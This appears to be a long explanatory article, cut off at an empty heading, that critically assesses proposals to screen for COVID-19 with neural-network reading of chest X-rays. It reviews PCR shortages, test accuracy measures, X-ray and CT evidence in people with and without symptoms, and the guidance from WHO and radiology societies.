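# AI reading of chest X-rays as a COVID-19 screening test alongside PCR: required accuracy, clinical validation and radiologist workload

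## The proposal to screen for COVID-19 with AI-read chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers proposed testing people for the infection with a computer program that examines chest X-rays. The standard laboratory test, polymerase chain reaction (PCR), detects the virus's genetic material in a swab, but in 2020 many laboratories could not run enough PCR tests. X-ray machines were already widespread, and neural networks, programs trained on labelled examples, had become good at sorting images. The researchers hoped that a network could find infected people, including those with no symptoms when tested, and reduce the workload of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images.

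### PCR testing and its shortages in 2020

Jawerth (2020), in *How is the COVID-19 virus detected using real time RT–PCR?*, describes the laboratory procedure. A health worker swabs the nose or throat. Laboratory staff treat the sample with chemicals that remove proteins and fats, leaving only the patient's RNA and, if the patient is infected, the virus's RNA. The PCR machine can copy only DNA, so an enzyme first converts the RNA into DNA, a step called reverse transcription (the "RT" in RT-PCR). Staff add short DNA fragments that attach to chosen parts of the viral sequence. The machine then heats and cools the mixture in cycles, each of which doubles the number of copies. The usual 35 cycles produce about 35 billion copies from one viral strand. Markers on the new copies release a fluorescent dye, and the result is positive if the fluorescence exceeds a set level. A laboratory can finish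 in three hours, though the average was six to eight.

PCR takes those hours only once the laboratory has both the sample and the chemicals. *Assessing critical gaps in COVID-19 testing capacity* (Torres, Sippy and Sacoto, 2021) examined the records of 55,063 people in Ecuador with suspected COVID-19 between late February and the end of April 2020. Results took three days on average, and 12.1% of samples took ten days or more. Samples sent to a laboratory in another province took 1.29 times as long as local ones. Until 6 April, the Galápagos Islands, which had the highest case rate in the country, had no laboratory of their own and shipped every swab to the mainland. Ecuador made none of its own laboratory supplies and ran short of swabs, RNA extraction kits and chemical reagents.

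Shortages were just as common elsewhere. *Improving testing capacity for COVID-19* reports stock-outs in Uganda, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but not in Senegal, the other country it covers. In the United States, public health laboratories could not verify some of the first test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent them, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). That summer, officials from seven of the eight states interviewed by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported past or continuing shortages of testing supplies. *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022* reports that laboratories' main difficulty between March and July 2020 was finding enough reagents to test acutely ill patients, which may have left few for testing people who felt well.

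In a survey of 360 laboratories in April and May 2020, which ran alongside *International external quality assessment for SARS-CoV-2 molecular detection*, almost 80% could return a result within 24 hours of receiving the sample. That figure excludes the time before the sample arrived, so waits in a place like the Galápagos could still have been long.

### Chest X-rays and the doctors who read them

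An X-ray machine sends a short burst of radiation through the chest onto a detector. Bone absorbs much of the radiation and appears white, soft tissue grey, and air black, so healthy lungs look dark. MedlinePlus, a US government health site, lists pneumonia among the things a chest X-ray can detect. Pneumonia shows as paler patches that radiologists call opacities. A chest X-ray is a flat image, while a CT scan builds cross-sections of the chest and usually gives more detail, but a CT scanner is expensive and hard to move.

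According to *Chest X-ray* (2024), a patient guide from the Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology, the examination usually takes less than 15 minutes, the equipment is relatively cheap and widely available, and staff can wheel a portable machine to a bedside. These advantages made the method look attractive for screening. A radiologist, rather than the technologist who takes the picture, interprets it and sends a signed report to the patient's doctor. The guide also warns that an X-ray cannot rule out every problem in the chest. An X-ray can show only an illness's effects on the tissue, which other infections can also cause, whereas PCR detects the virus itself.

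### How a neural network scores an X-ray

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. The usual program for analysing such grids is a convolutional neural network, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, describe as a stack of convolution, pooling and fully connected layers. A convolution layer slides small filters across the image and records where each filter's pattern, such as an edge, occurs. A pooling layer shrinks that record, typically by keeping the strongest responses. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, the fully connected layers combine the remaining features into a score for COVID-19, for example between 0 and 1.

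Nobody writes the filters by hand. Training sets them, and *A Deep Learning Approach for the Morphological Recognition of Reactive Lymphocytes* (2022), which applied the same method to blood cells, lays out the loop. The program passes labelled images through the network, compares the output with the experts' labels, computes a measure of error (the loss) and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the loss smaller. With only two possible labels, a common loss for a single image is

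loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the network's score and y is 1 if the label is COVID-19 and 0 if it is not. A COVID-19 image that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. One that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh most. Each weight θ then moves a small step against the slope of the loss, θ(new) = θ(old) − ηg, where g is the estimated slope and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times. Nothing in the procedure confines the network to signs of disease: any feature of the images that predicts the label will bring the loss down.

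X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so researchers often began with a network already trained on other images, a technique called transfer learning. In *Fine-Tuning Convolutional Neural Networks for COVID-19 Detection from Chest X-ray Images*, Zhao, Jiang and Qiu (2021) took a network trained on 14.2 million general images and trained it further on chest X-rays. It identified 93.0% of the COVID-19 images in a test set of 400, compared with 85.5% for the same design starting from random weights.

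### How researchers measure a test

Researchers measure a test's accuracy against a reference standard, a method whose results they treat as the truth. For COVID-19, this is usually PCR. The older term was "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (2017) notes that writers have moved away from it because the chosen method may itself be open to doubt. PCR is open to doubt because it misses some infections. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Screening COVID-19 Patients Using Digital Images* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that PCR detects about 73% of infections from a nasal swab and 61% from a throat swab.

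In an invented example, 100 patients each have a PCR test and an X-ray that a network scores, and PCR finds 20 of them infected.

| Network's result | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Negative | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative, here 72 of 80, also 90%. Prevalence is the share of tested people who are infected, here 20%. A patient with a result wants to know its predictive value, which is the chance that the result is right. This is 18 of 26, or 69%, for a positive result and 72 of 74, or 97%, for a negative one.

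Sensitivity and specificity are generally stable for a given test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) explains, while predictive values change with prevalence. If only 10 of the 100 patients were infected, the same test would catch 9 of them and raise 9 false alarms among the other 90, so a positive result would be right half the time. Many papers on COVID-19 networks report accuracy first, meaning the share of all results that are right. Accuracy in the table is 90%, but a program that called every patient in the table negative would reach 80% without detecting any infections.

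The network outputs a score, so screening patients with it requires an operating threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive. Zhao and colleagues set theirs at 0.5. A lower threshold catches more infected people but also flags more healthy ones, and *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* (2017) notes that changing the threshold cannot raise both sensitivity and specificity. Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare networks without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the software scores a random infected person above a random uninfected one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

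### The argument

Azeem, Javaid and colleagues (2023) argue for X-ray screening in one paragraph of a long review, *Neural Networks for the Detection of COVID-19 and Other Diseases*. They support one step of the argument, the accuracy of the networks, in the pages that follow. The argument has four premises and two conclusions.

1. Premise 1: PCR, the main screening test, is costly and can run short.
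2. Premise 2: People with COVID-19 have irregularities in the chest, especially the lungs, which radiography can show.
3. Premise 3: Reading the images takes specialist radiologists, who are not always available.
4. Premise 4: Neural networks can read the images accurately.

- Conclusion A: Screening by network-read X-ray is a promising way to test asymptomatic people for COVID-19.
- Conclusion B: An automated system of this kind would lessen radiologists' workload.

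Premise 1 holds for many places in 2020, although the evidence points to reagent shortages and distant laboratories at least as much as to price. For premise 4, Azeem and colleagues list twelve earlier networks with accuracies between 84.76% and 98.91%, and report 97.8% for their own, ConXNet. They note in the same table that several of the datasets were too small to be reliable; one network used fewer than 200 images.

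The step from premise 2 to conclusion A is weak. The premise concerns people "affected with COVID-19" in general, while the conclusion concerns infected people who feel well. The conclusion follows only if asymptomatic people also have visible lung changes, and often enough for a test to rely on. Azeem and colleagues give no figure for how often this happens. They write that the method "is assumed to be a promising technique" for such patients, and their paper leaves this as an assumption.

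The proposal is strongest for a town with an X-ray machine but no PCR laboratory. Swabs there must be sent away for testing, while a digital image can be sent across the country in seconds, or read on site if the software runs on a local computer. A test that misses some infections but gives a result within an hour may prevent more transmission than a more accurate one that takes ten days, by which time the patient has already exposed their contacts. The network could therefore be useful without matching PCR, as long as it is accurate enough to act on in the people it would actually test.

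### How widespread the proposal was

In *An Effective Deep Learning Model for Health Monitoring and Detection of COVID-19*, Biradar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2022) made much the same case, but for rural hospitals without radiologists. A patient would use a smartphone app to find a testing centre and book a visit. Staff there would upload the chest X-ray, and a neural network on remote servers, trained on 234 images, would return the result. They described PCR as slow and tedious, and expected the software to relieve overworked radiologists.

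Zhao and colleagues wanted to use software to check routine hospital X-rays for signs of COVID-19, because nobody could check them all by hand. This approach is more economical because it needs no additional X-rays. It would also screen people who already have a reason to be in a radiology department, rather than the healthy public.

Poly and colleagues pooled 16 studies from the first four months of 2020, half on X-rays and half on CT scans, and estimated a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96%. For the X-ray studies alone, the figures were 96% and 97%. They suggested that such tools could help hospitals short of staff and testing kits and could reduce radiologists' workload. But they also rated all 16 studies at high risk of bias in the reference standard, the method for deciding which patients count as infected. Pooling the studies does not remove that risk, however many images are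 included.

The literature grew very fast in 2020. In *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, Born, Beymer and colleagues (2021) found 827 papers from that year, in PubMed and on preprint servers, that mentioned artificial intelligence, medical imaging and COVID-19 together. They reviewed 463 by hand. Of these, half used chest X-rays and 72% aimed at diagnosis, including 87% of the X-ray papers. Clinicians focused more on CT, which was the subject of 84% of the clinical papers on lung imaging of COVID-19, while only 10% dealt with X-rays.

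Born and colleagues also scored each paper for quality and readiness for clinical use. They rated almost 70% of the papers as low in maturity and 12 papers (2.7%) as high. X-ray papers scored lower than CT papers on average. Nearly 70% of the papers relied on public image collections, which typically covered no more than a few hundred patients and included little information about them. These counts only cover papers up to the end of 2020, but Biradar and colleagues were still making the argument in August 2022, as were Azeem and colleagues in July 2023.

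### Two conclusions that can come apart

A network that reads chest X-rays could detect COVID-19 infection without saving radiologists' time, or the reverse. Papers on the subject tend to state the two conclusions together, as though detecting infection must also save time.

Suppose first that the network can find infection in people without symptoms. Screening them would require X-rays that no doctor would otherwise have ordered, which would add to radiologists' work if they had to confirm each positive result or sign a report on every image. With the test in the table above, screening 1,000 people at a prevalence of 10% would produce 180 positive results to check, half of them false.

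A network that cannot detect asymptomatic infection might still recognise normal X-rays among patients whom a hospital already images for cough, fever or injury, and so let radiologists read those faster or later. That would save time even if the software gave no score for COVID-19. Conclusion A therefore depends on what infection does to the lungs and how often the network is right about it. Conclusion B depends on who would otherwise have read the images and what the hospital lets the software decide alone.

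## What a chest X-ray shows in infected people with and without symptoms

PCR detects the virus itself, but an X-ray shows an infection only once fluid and inflamed tissue have displaced enough air in the lungs to absorb more of the beam. Premise 2, that people with COVID-19 have chest changes that an X-ray can show, therefore holds only when the infection has reached and damaged the lungs.

The gap between infection and lung damage is clearest in people infected on purpose. In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (2022), Killingley, Mann and colleagues put drops containing the virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29, and 18 became infected. PCR detected the virus in the throat about 40 hours after the drops and in the nose after 58 hours. Virus levels in the nose typically peaked at hundreds of millions of copies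 per millilitre. Two of the 18 never had symptoms, and virus levels could be high even without symptoms. The first ten volunteers were to receive an antiviral drug if infected. For the rest, doctors kept an antibody treatment ready for anyone with warning signs, such as a persistent fever or more than mild changes on a CT scan, and nobody needed it. Some volunteers may still have had mild lung changes, and older people might have fared worse.

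*Human challenge models for vaccine development* (2025), a meeting report, describes other volunteers in the same programme who had isolated positive PCR results but no symptoms, no sustained infection and no antibodies. An X-ray would almost certainly have missed them, but this would not matter much, since they were probably little danger to anyone.

### How the findings change with time and severity

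The typical early sign is a ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch through which a radiologist can still see the lung's blood vessels. Denser patches, called consolidation, hide the vessels. According to *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia* (2021), an X-ray can miss early haze if it is too thin to show, or if it lies at the base of the lungs or behind the heart, where other structures cover it in a flat image.

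Inui, Gonoi and colleagues (2021), in *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring*, a review, bring together figures on timing. One estimate they cite is that PCR misses every infection on the day it happens, 38% on the day symptoms start and 20% three days later, after which it misses more again. They also cite a study of 240 mildly ill COVID-19 patients, in which the sensitivity of X-rays rose with time:

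| Days since symptoms began | Sensitivity of chest X-ray |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 63.3% |
| 3–5 | 72% |
| 6–9 | 81.2% |
| More than 9 | 83.9% |

Among these 240 patients, all of whom had COVID-19, X-rays detected the infection about as well as PCR does on the day symptoms begin. That would support the proposal, but the figures don't measure how often uninfected patients have similar opacities.

In *Diagnostic and Prognostic Value of Chest Radiographs for COVID-19 at Presentation* (Kerpel, Apter and colleagues, 2020), two radiologists read chest X-rays from an Israeli emergency department without knowing the patients' PCR results. The X-rays were taken in March 2020, 104 from patients with a positive PCR and 75 from patients with at least two negative ones. When any opacity counted as a positive, the radiologists had sensitivities of 87% and 69% but specificities of only 25% and 27%, because about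 three-quarters of the uninfected patients had opacities too. Many of these uninfected patients were seriously ill with something else, including 44% with heart disease and 24% with active cancer.

The radiologists also scored how extensive and dense the opacities were. A higher score made COVID-19 less likely among patients who arrived within two days of their first symptoms, but more likely from the sixth day onward. A network that had learned to associate more opacity with COVID-19 from patients in their second week of symptoms would therefore give higher scores to the early arrivals who were less likely to have it.

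CT shows a similar delay. One group of patients in *Evaluating clinical characteristics studies produced early in the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021) had scans within two days of their first symptoms, and 20 of the 36 scans were normal. In *Temporal radiographic changes in COVID-19 patients* (2020), the changes on CT peaked around day 12 in patients with pneumonia, with a median peak score of 10, and around day 14 in those with severe pneumonia, with a median of 24.5. X-ray findings peak 10 to 12 days after symptoms begin, which is late for a screening test meant to isolate people while they can still infect others. In Killingley and colleagues' volunteers, live virus had gone from the nose an average of about ten days after the drops, or roughly a week after symptoms began. Sicker patients may stay infectious for longer, but in mild cases the X-ray is most informative when isolation no longer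 matters much.

How often infected people have an abnormal X-ray depends on severity as much as on timing. Inui and colleagues cite one of the first reports from Wuhan, in which all 99 hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray and a third had failing organs. The share was 69% on admission in a cohort of 64 patients, most of them with symptoms, and 50% in a cohort of 338, more than half of them outpatients. *The humble chest radiograph* adds a cohort from Detroit, where the share was 85.7%, and attributes the differences between cohorts to public health policy. Hospitals mostly saw advanced disease where officials told people to stay at home until they felt ill. Where officials traced and tested contacts, hospitals saw infections early, and the X-rays were more often normal. A screening programme would be closer to the second situation.

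Abdel-Tawab, Basha and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of the CO-RADS and the RSNA chest CT classification system*, seem to report the steepest rise in detection with severity. CT identified 9.4% of infected patients with mild or no symptoms, 94.7% of moderate cases and 97.8% of severe ones. This result is partly circular, because they classed patients as mild if imaging showed no pneumonia and as moderate if it did.

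### The Cochrane review

The broadest evidence on human readers comes from Cochrane's *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, the May 2022 edition of a review by an organisation that pools medical studies. It covers 98 studies published up to 17 February 2021. The reviewers left out case-control studies, which recruit known patients and known healthy people separately and so tend to flatter a test. In people whom doctors suspected of having COVID-19, they found:

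| Method | Studies | People (share infected) | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 17 | 8,529 (62%) | 73.1% (64.1–80.5) | 73.3% (61.9–82.2) |
| CT | 69 | 28,285 (51%) | 86.9% (83.6–89.6) | 78.3% (73.7–82.3) |
| Lung ultrasound | 15 | 2,410 (48%) | 88.9% (84.9–92.0) | 72.2% (58.8–82.5) |

On average, X-rays missed about a quarter of infected people and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the others. Results varied widely between studies, with sensitivity ranging from 44% to 94% and specificity from 24% to 93%. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high or unclear in 53% of all the studies for how they chose participants, and in 65% for the reference standard. In the thesis *Cochrane 'living' systematic review on diagnostic accuracy of imaging for COVID-19*, Islam (2022), one of the review's leaders, points out that many studies did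 not explain who got an image. If doctors sent only the sicker patients for imaging, the true sensitivity among all suspected patients would be lower. Islam also notes that the results apply mostly to images that radiologists read.

Among 177 people whose first PCR was negative and a later one positive, CT was already abnormal in an estimated 75.8%, though the interval is wide (45.3% to 92.2%). In people who are ill, imaging can therefore detect infections that a swab has missed. The review has no comparable estimate for X-rays.

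### Infected people without symptoms

Ten of the studies tested people without symptoms, 3,548 in all, of whom 364 were infected. Seven used CT, with a pooled sensitivity of 55.7% (35.4% to 74.3%) and a specificity of 91.1% (82.6% to 95.7%). Two used ultrasound and only one used X-rays. According to Islam, the X-ray study tested 85 people, four of them infected, and found a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 74.0%. X-rays therefore detected three of the four infections, and an exact 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 19% to 99%. By early 2021, a search of the world's literature had found only these four infected people as direct evidence on the proposal's central claim.

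Far more data came from Singapore, though without an uninfected group for comparison. In May 2020 the virus was spreading through shared housing for foreign workers, and the authorities moved infected men with few or no symptoms into an exhibition centre. Kuo and colleagues (2020), in *Utility of Screening Chest Radiographs*, reviewed the records of 5,621 of them, all with a positive PCR. Staff had X-rayed the 1,964 men who were aged 36 or over and had no earlier chest image. Of these X-rays, 39 (2.0%) showed signs of lung infection. Four of the 39 men later needed oxygen, and all four had symptoms.

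That 2.0% is probably too low for infected people in general. All the patients were men, with a mean age of 37 and none over 60, though those who had X-rays were from the older part of that range. The centre took patients who needed little care, so those with obvious pneumonia were probably in hospital already. Staff did not X-ray men who had already had a chest image, and these may have been the ones doctors worried about. The human readers may also have missed faint changes. Even so, if the true share in such a group were five times as high, an X-ray would still miss nine infected people in ten. Charles Goh, the senior author, explains in SingHealth's *No x-rays for mild cases* that most people with COVID-19 do not develop a lung infection.

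CT is more sensitive than X-ray, and several CT studies split their patients by symptoms. The largest of these, *Diagnostic performance of chest CT for SARS-CoV-2 infection in individuals with or without COVID-19 symptoms* (2020), covers 859 people with symptoms and 1,138 without, the latter admitted to hospital for unrelated emergencies. Everyone had both a PCR test and a CT scan. *Comparison of the RSNA chest CT classification system and CO-RADS system* (Sheha, Mohamed and colleagues, 2022) is a similar study of 251 patients in Cairo. Inui and colleagues cite a third study, of a mass infection in Japan.

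| Source | Infected, with symptoms: flagged by CT | Infected, no symptoms: flagged by CT | Uninfected, no symptoms: flagged by CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic performance of chest CT for SARS-CoV-2 infection in individuals* | 89% (319 of 358) | 45% (27 of 60) | 11% |
| Sheha and colleagues | 77% (72 of 93) | 40% (17 of 43) | 29% (21 of 73) |
| Japanese study in Inui and colleagues | 79% | 54% | Not given |
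| Cochrane, pooled | 87% (suspected cases) | 56% | 9% |

The last column matters because a scan that flags 40% of infected people is much less useful if it also flags 29% of uninfected ones. That difference, reported by Sheha and colleagues, was not statistically significant. Older hospital patients often have lung abnormalities. In *The utility of chest computed tomography (CT) and RT-PCR screening*, Shah, Walkoff and colleagues (2020) scanned 625 people without symptoms before procedures at the Mayo Clinic, and 105 of the scans had some feature of pneumonia. PCR found one infected person, whose scan looked atypical for COVID-19. The only scan with features typical of COVID-19 came from a patient with lupus who twice tested negative.

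Still, many infected people who feel well have changes visible on CT, though an X-ray of the same people would show less. *Epidemiological, Radiographical, and Laboratorial Characteristics of Chinese Asymptomatic Cases With COVID-19* (2022), a meta-analysis, also reports a high proportion with abnormal scans, but it advises against replacing PCR with CT because so many others had no abnormalities.

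X-raying people who feel well can be worthwhile for other diseases. *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam* (2026) describes a programme that X-rayed 339,247 people without symptoms. Laboratory tests then confirmed tuberculosis in 1,440 of them, or one in 236. Tuberculosis can damage the lungs for months before a person feels ill, whereas COVID-19 usually runs its course within weeks, and people are infectious near the beginning.

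### Whether a network could see what radiologists miss

All of this evidence comes from X-rays read by people, and a neural network might detect changes that a radiologist would not recognise as an opacity, such as a slight change in texture. Two findings give this idea some support. Kerpel and colleagues' two radiologists, with 28 and 40 years of experience, agreed only moderately on whether an X-ray showed any opacity, so a network could improve on them by being more consistent. CT also shows changes in perhaps half of infected people without symptoms, and some of those changes may leave a faint mark on an X-ray that people overlook.

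In *Identification of Asymptomatic COVID-19 Patients on Chest CT Images*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained six networks to distinguish CT images of infected people without symptoms from those of healthy people. They used 2,500 images from one Chinese hospital for training and tested the networks on 200 from another. The best network was right 98.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% and 75.5% for two radiologists. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the networks' ability to capture subtle differences that radiologists cannot detect.

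The experiment does not establish this. The radiologists did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the images must have contained visible signs. Yin and colleagues used CT images rather than X-rays, and they report the number of images but not the number of patients. One CT scan yields many images, so 200 of them could come from a small number of people. They give no ages or medical histories, so the infected and healthy groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the virus, and a network can use such differences to tell the groups apart. Testing on a second hospital's images is a strength, but it does not solve this problem if the groups differed in the same way there.

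### Why a network cannot find an infection that leaves no trace

Software cannot recover information that the image does not contain. If infection changes nothing in the chest, X-rays of infected and uninfected people will have the same distribution. A network that calculates its score from the image alone will then produce the same distribution of scores for both groups. It will flag the same share of each group at every threshold, so its AUROC will be 0.5, however large the network or its training set.

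In practice some infected people have a trace in the image and others do not. Call the share with a trace *v*, whether or not a radiologist can see it, and call the share of uninfected people whom the network flags *F* (one minus the specificity). At best the network catches everyone with a trace. It flags the rest of the infected only as often as it flags the uninfected, so

sensitivity ≤ *v* + (1 − *v*)*F*

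If 2% of infected people have signs of the disease on a chest X-ray, as in Singapore, and the AI's specificity is 90%, its sensitivity cannot exceed 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or about 12%. About 10 of those 12 percentage points would come from infected people with no signs on their X-rays, whom the AI would flag at the same 10% rate as uninfected people.

The formula can also give the share of infected people who must have a trace for a network to reach a given accuracy. For 90% sensitivity at 90% specificity, that share is at least 89%. Cochrane's pooled CT figures for people without symptoms imply a share of at least 51%, and Sheha and colleagues' figures imply only 15%. The best network in Yin and colleagues' test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 98%, which would require a trace in at least 98% of the images from infected people. That is hard to believe, because in some people the infection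 may never get past the nose and throat.

The defender's claim about *v* is therefore that most infected people's X-rays that look normal to a radiologist carry a mark of the infection. To test this, researchers could recruit people without symptoms before anyone knew who was infected, and give each a PCR test and an X-ray on the same day, using the same X-ray machine for everyone. Several radiologists, unaware of the PCR results, would set aside every X-ray with a visible abnormality. A network that had never been trained on these people would then score only the X-rays that all the radiologists called normal. If the infected and uninfected groups were similar in age and health, an AUROC reliably above 0.5 would be evidence of a trace the radiologists couldn't see. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5 when the researchers blanked out the lungs, that would suggest the trace was in the lungs rather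 than elsewhere in the image.

The hospital study of 1,138 people without symptoms was close to this design but used CT instead of X-rays. Its radiologists did not flag 33 of the 60 infected people or about 960 of the uninfected people, and researchers could test whether a network can tell these two groups apart. A deliberate infection study would allow a better comparison, because each person's X-rays can be compared before and after exposure. Killingley and colleagues X-rayed their volunteers before the experiment. A second X-ray a week after the volunteers received the virus drops would show whether a network's score had risen in the 18 who became infected and stayed level in the 16 who did not, although with so few people only a strong sign of infection would be detectable.

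## Screening, triage or diagnosis: the jobs an X-ray could do beside PCR

How accurate a chest X-ray must be depends on what the doctor or health service will do with the result. An X-ray that misses most infections in people who feel well might still help an emergency doctor, who sees sicker patients and has other questions to answer. Chest X-rays could be used alongside PCR in five ways.

| Use | What follows from the X-ray | What a mistake leads to |
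|---|---|---|
| Replacing PCR | It alone decides who isolates | Infected people carry on as normal, or uninfected people isolate for nothing |
| Choosing who gets PCR | Staff swab only people with a positive X-ray | Infected people with clear X-rays go untested |
| Acting before the PCR result arrives | Doctors choose a ward, then correct the choice if PCR disagrees | An uninfected patient spends hours or days among infected ones, or the reverse |
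| Checking a negative PCR | A positive X-ray leads to another swab and longer isolation | Doctors stop looking too early, or keep a bed blocked |
| Judging severity | Doctors see how much of the lung is affected | A patient goes home and gets worse |

If a patient is also waiting for a PCR result, a mistake in reading the X-ray lasts only until that result arrives, but if the X-ray has replaced PCR, the mistake may never be discovered. Using X-rays to judge severity does not depend on detecting the virus.

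### What papers mean by "screening"

In the strict sense, screening means testing people who have not sought care for symptoms. Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues (2023) followed this definition in *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*, reserving "screening" for people without symptoms and "diagnosis" for people with them. They also separated random screening from the testing of known contacts.

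Many papers use "screening" more loosely. An update for radiologists, *COVID-19*, uses the phrase "screening patients under clinical suspicion of COVID-19" for people whom a doctor already has a reason to test. The Singapore study of 5,621 men has "screening" in its title, but all of them had already tested positive, and the X-rays were used to find pneumonia. Flor, Saggiante and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, discuss CT as a "screening test" for patients arriving at a Milan emergency department with suspected COVID-19.

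The loose usage matters because an X-ray detects more infections in sicker people. In the Milan data, an expert radiologist's sensitivity was 82.6% among admitted patients and 49.2% among those not admitted, and all of them were ill enough to come to an emergency department. A reader who saw the 82.6% figure in a paper about "screening" and applied it to the healthy public would badly overestimate how many infections X-rays would detect.

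### What WHO advised

The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* on 11 June 2020, after several governments asked when doctors should use chest imaging. The guide covers X-rays, CT and lung ultrasound. A second edition (WHO, 2022) replaced it and kept the same advice on diagnosis, except that rapid antigen tests now counted alongside PCR.

| Patients | WHO's suggestion | Evidence, 2020 | Evidence, 2022 | Evidence for X-rays alone, 2022 |
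|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of COVID-19 patients, without symptoms | Do not use chest imaging for diagnosis | Expert opinion | Low certainty | Very low |
| Patients with symptoms and suspected COVID-19, where PCR is available with timely results | Do not use chest imaging for diagnosis | Low certainty | Moderate certainty | Low |
| The same patients, where PCR is unavailable, delayed, or negative despite high clinical suspicion | Use chest imaging as one part of the diagnosis | Low certainty | Moderate certainty | Low |

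All three suggestions are conditional. In WHO's system, this means that the benefits probably outweigh the harms under certain conditions, and that many patients might reasonably choose otherwise.

WHO's advice on contacts bears directly on conclusion A. Its panel suggested not imaging them, even where PCR was unavailable, late or initially negative, which is where the case for X-ray screening is strongest. Its reviewers had found no study of the question. In the voting records that WHO published with the guide, five of nine voters expected trivial benefits, six of nine expected moderate harms, and ten of twelve expected large costs. Of the 14 who voted on the recommendation itself, seven wanted a strong recommendation against imaging, three wanted a conditional one against it, three favoured imaging and one was neutral.

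These votes also covered CT, and a panel asked only about portable X-rays might have worried less about cost. Expert opinion without studies is also weak evidence that a method fails. By the second edition, WHO could cite one indirect study, of CT in people without COVID-19 symptoms who were in hospital for other reasons. With a strict definition of a positive scan, CT had a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of 98%; with a looser one, 32% and 94%. The second edition also notes that contacts often quarantine without any test, so a town without PCR could quarantine contacts instead of X-raying them.

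For patients with symptoms, the higher grades of 2022 are based on CT studies. The 2020 review found three X-ray studies, with a median sensitivity of 64% and a median specificity of 82%. The later review pooled six X-ray studies and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 71%, close to Cochrane's figures. WHO's reviewers rated four of the six at high risk of bias. Elie Akl, who co-chaired the panel, says in RSNA's *WHO Issues Global Guidance for Chest Imaging in COVID-19* that there was not enough evidence to prefer one imaging method over another.

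WHO also advised that the patients most likely to benefit are those with severe symptoms, those who need an urgent procedure or must come into hospital anyway, and those who live in crowded homes or with vulnerable people. Even if the X-ray is clear, patients sent home should follow the quarantine rules until they have a firm diagnosis, and hospital staff should keep up their precautions. Under the case definitions in the second edition, suggestive imaging findings change a "suspected" case to a "probable" one, but only a test for the virus can make it "confirmed". A doctor could therefore use an X-ray in place of PCR to help decide how to manage a patient, but not to confirm the diagnosis.

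WHO's reviewers excluded studies of neural networks from the evidence for this advice because many used image banks with little clinical information, typically compared known COVID-19 patients with separately chosen controls, and often lacked independent validation. Both editions list artificial intelligence as a subject for research.

WHO was more favourable to using imaging to assess severity. It suggested using imaging with clinical and laboratory findings to decide whether a mildly ill patient should enter hospital, whether a sicker one needs intensive care, and how to treat those already admitted. These suggestions rested on expert opinion or very low certainty evidence in 2020, but by 2022 WHO graded the certainty of the evidence for all three as moderate.

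### Where the radiologists' societies differed

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2020) was stricter, advising in an update on 22 March that a viral test must confirm the diagnosis even when an X-ray or CT scan suggests COVID-19. It opposed using CT for screening or as a first test, but accepted portable X-rays where a doctor considered them necessary. Some American practices were already using CT to decide whom to test, and the college strongly urged caution about this. A normal scan does not exclude the infection, and an abnormal one could be caused by influenza, which was then much more common in the United States. The same objections apply to X-rays, which miss more cases than CT. An imaging room might also have to stay empty for about an hour after each infected patient, depending on its ventilation.

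In April, the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, published *The Role of Chest Imaging in Patient Management during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Rubin, Ryerson and colleagues, 2020). The society agreed with the American College of Radiology that imaging should not be a routine screening test for people without symptoms, but disagreed about its use in hospitals that were running out of beds and staff. PCR results then took from 6 to more than 48 hours, too long to wait before deciding who got a bed or a ventilator. The society advised that where the virus was widespread, doctors could treat suggestive imaging as a presumptive diagnosis in patients with moderate to severe symptoms, even if a first viral test was negative.

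The Fleischner panel included doctors who had worked under such conditions in Wuhan, northern Italy and New York, and the statement cites their experience as its reason for departing from the American advice. It describes the research evidence as scant, and it gives imaging no role in mildly ill patients where resources are short. Using X-rays to ration PCR would mostly affect such patients, so even the more permissive of the two societies would not have supported it.

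Yaacoub and colleagues, some of whom had coordinated the WHO guide, later compared its advice with that of 22 other guidelines. In those guidelines, 44 recommendations addressed the same questions closely enough to compare. Of these, 36 agreed with WHO's in direction, though only eight of the 36 also matched in strength. The remaining eight recommended the opposite. The researchers had to infer strength from words such as "should" and "may", so the agreement on direction is more reliable.

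### X-rays in a Milan emergency department

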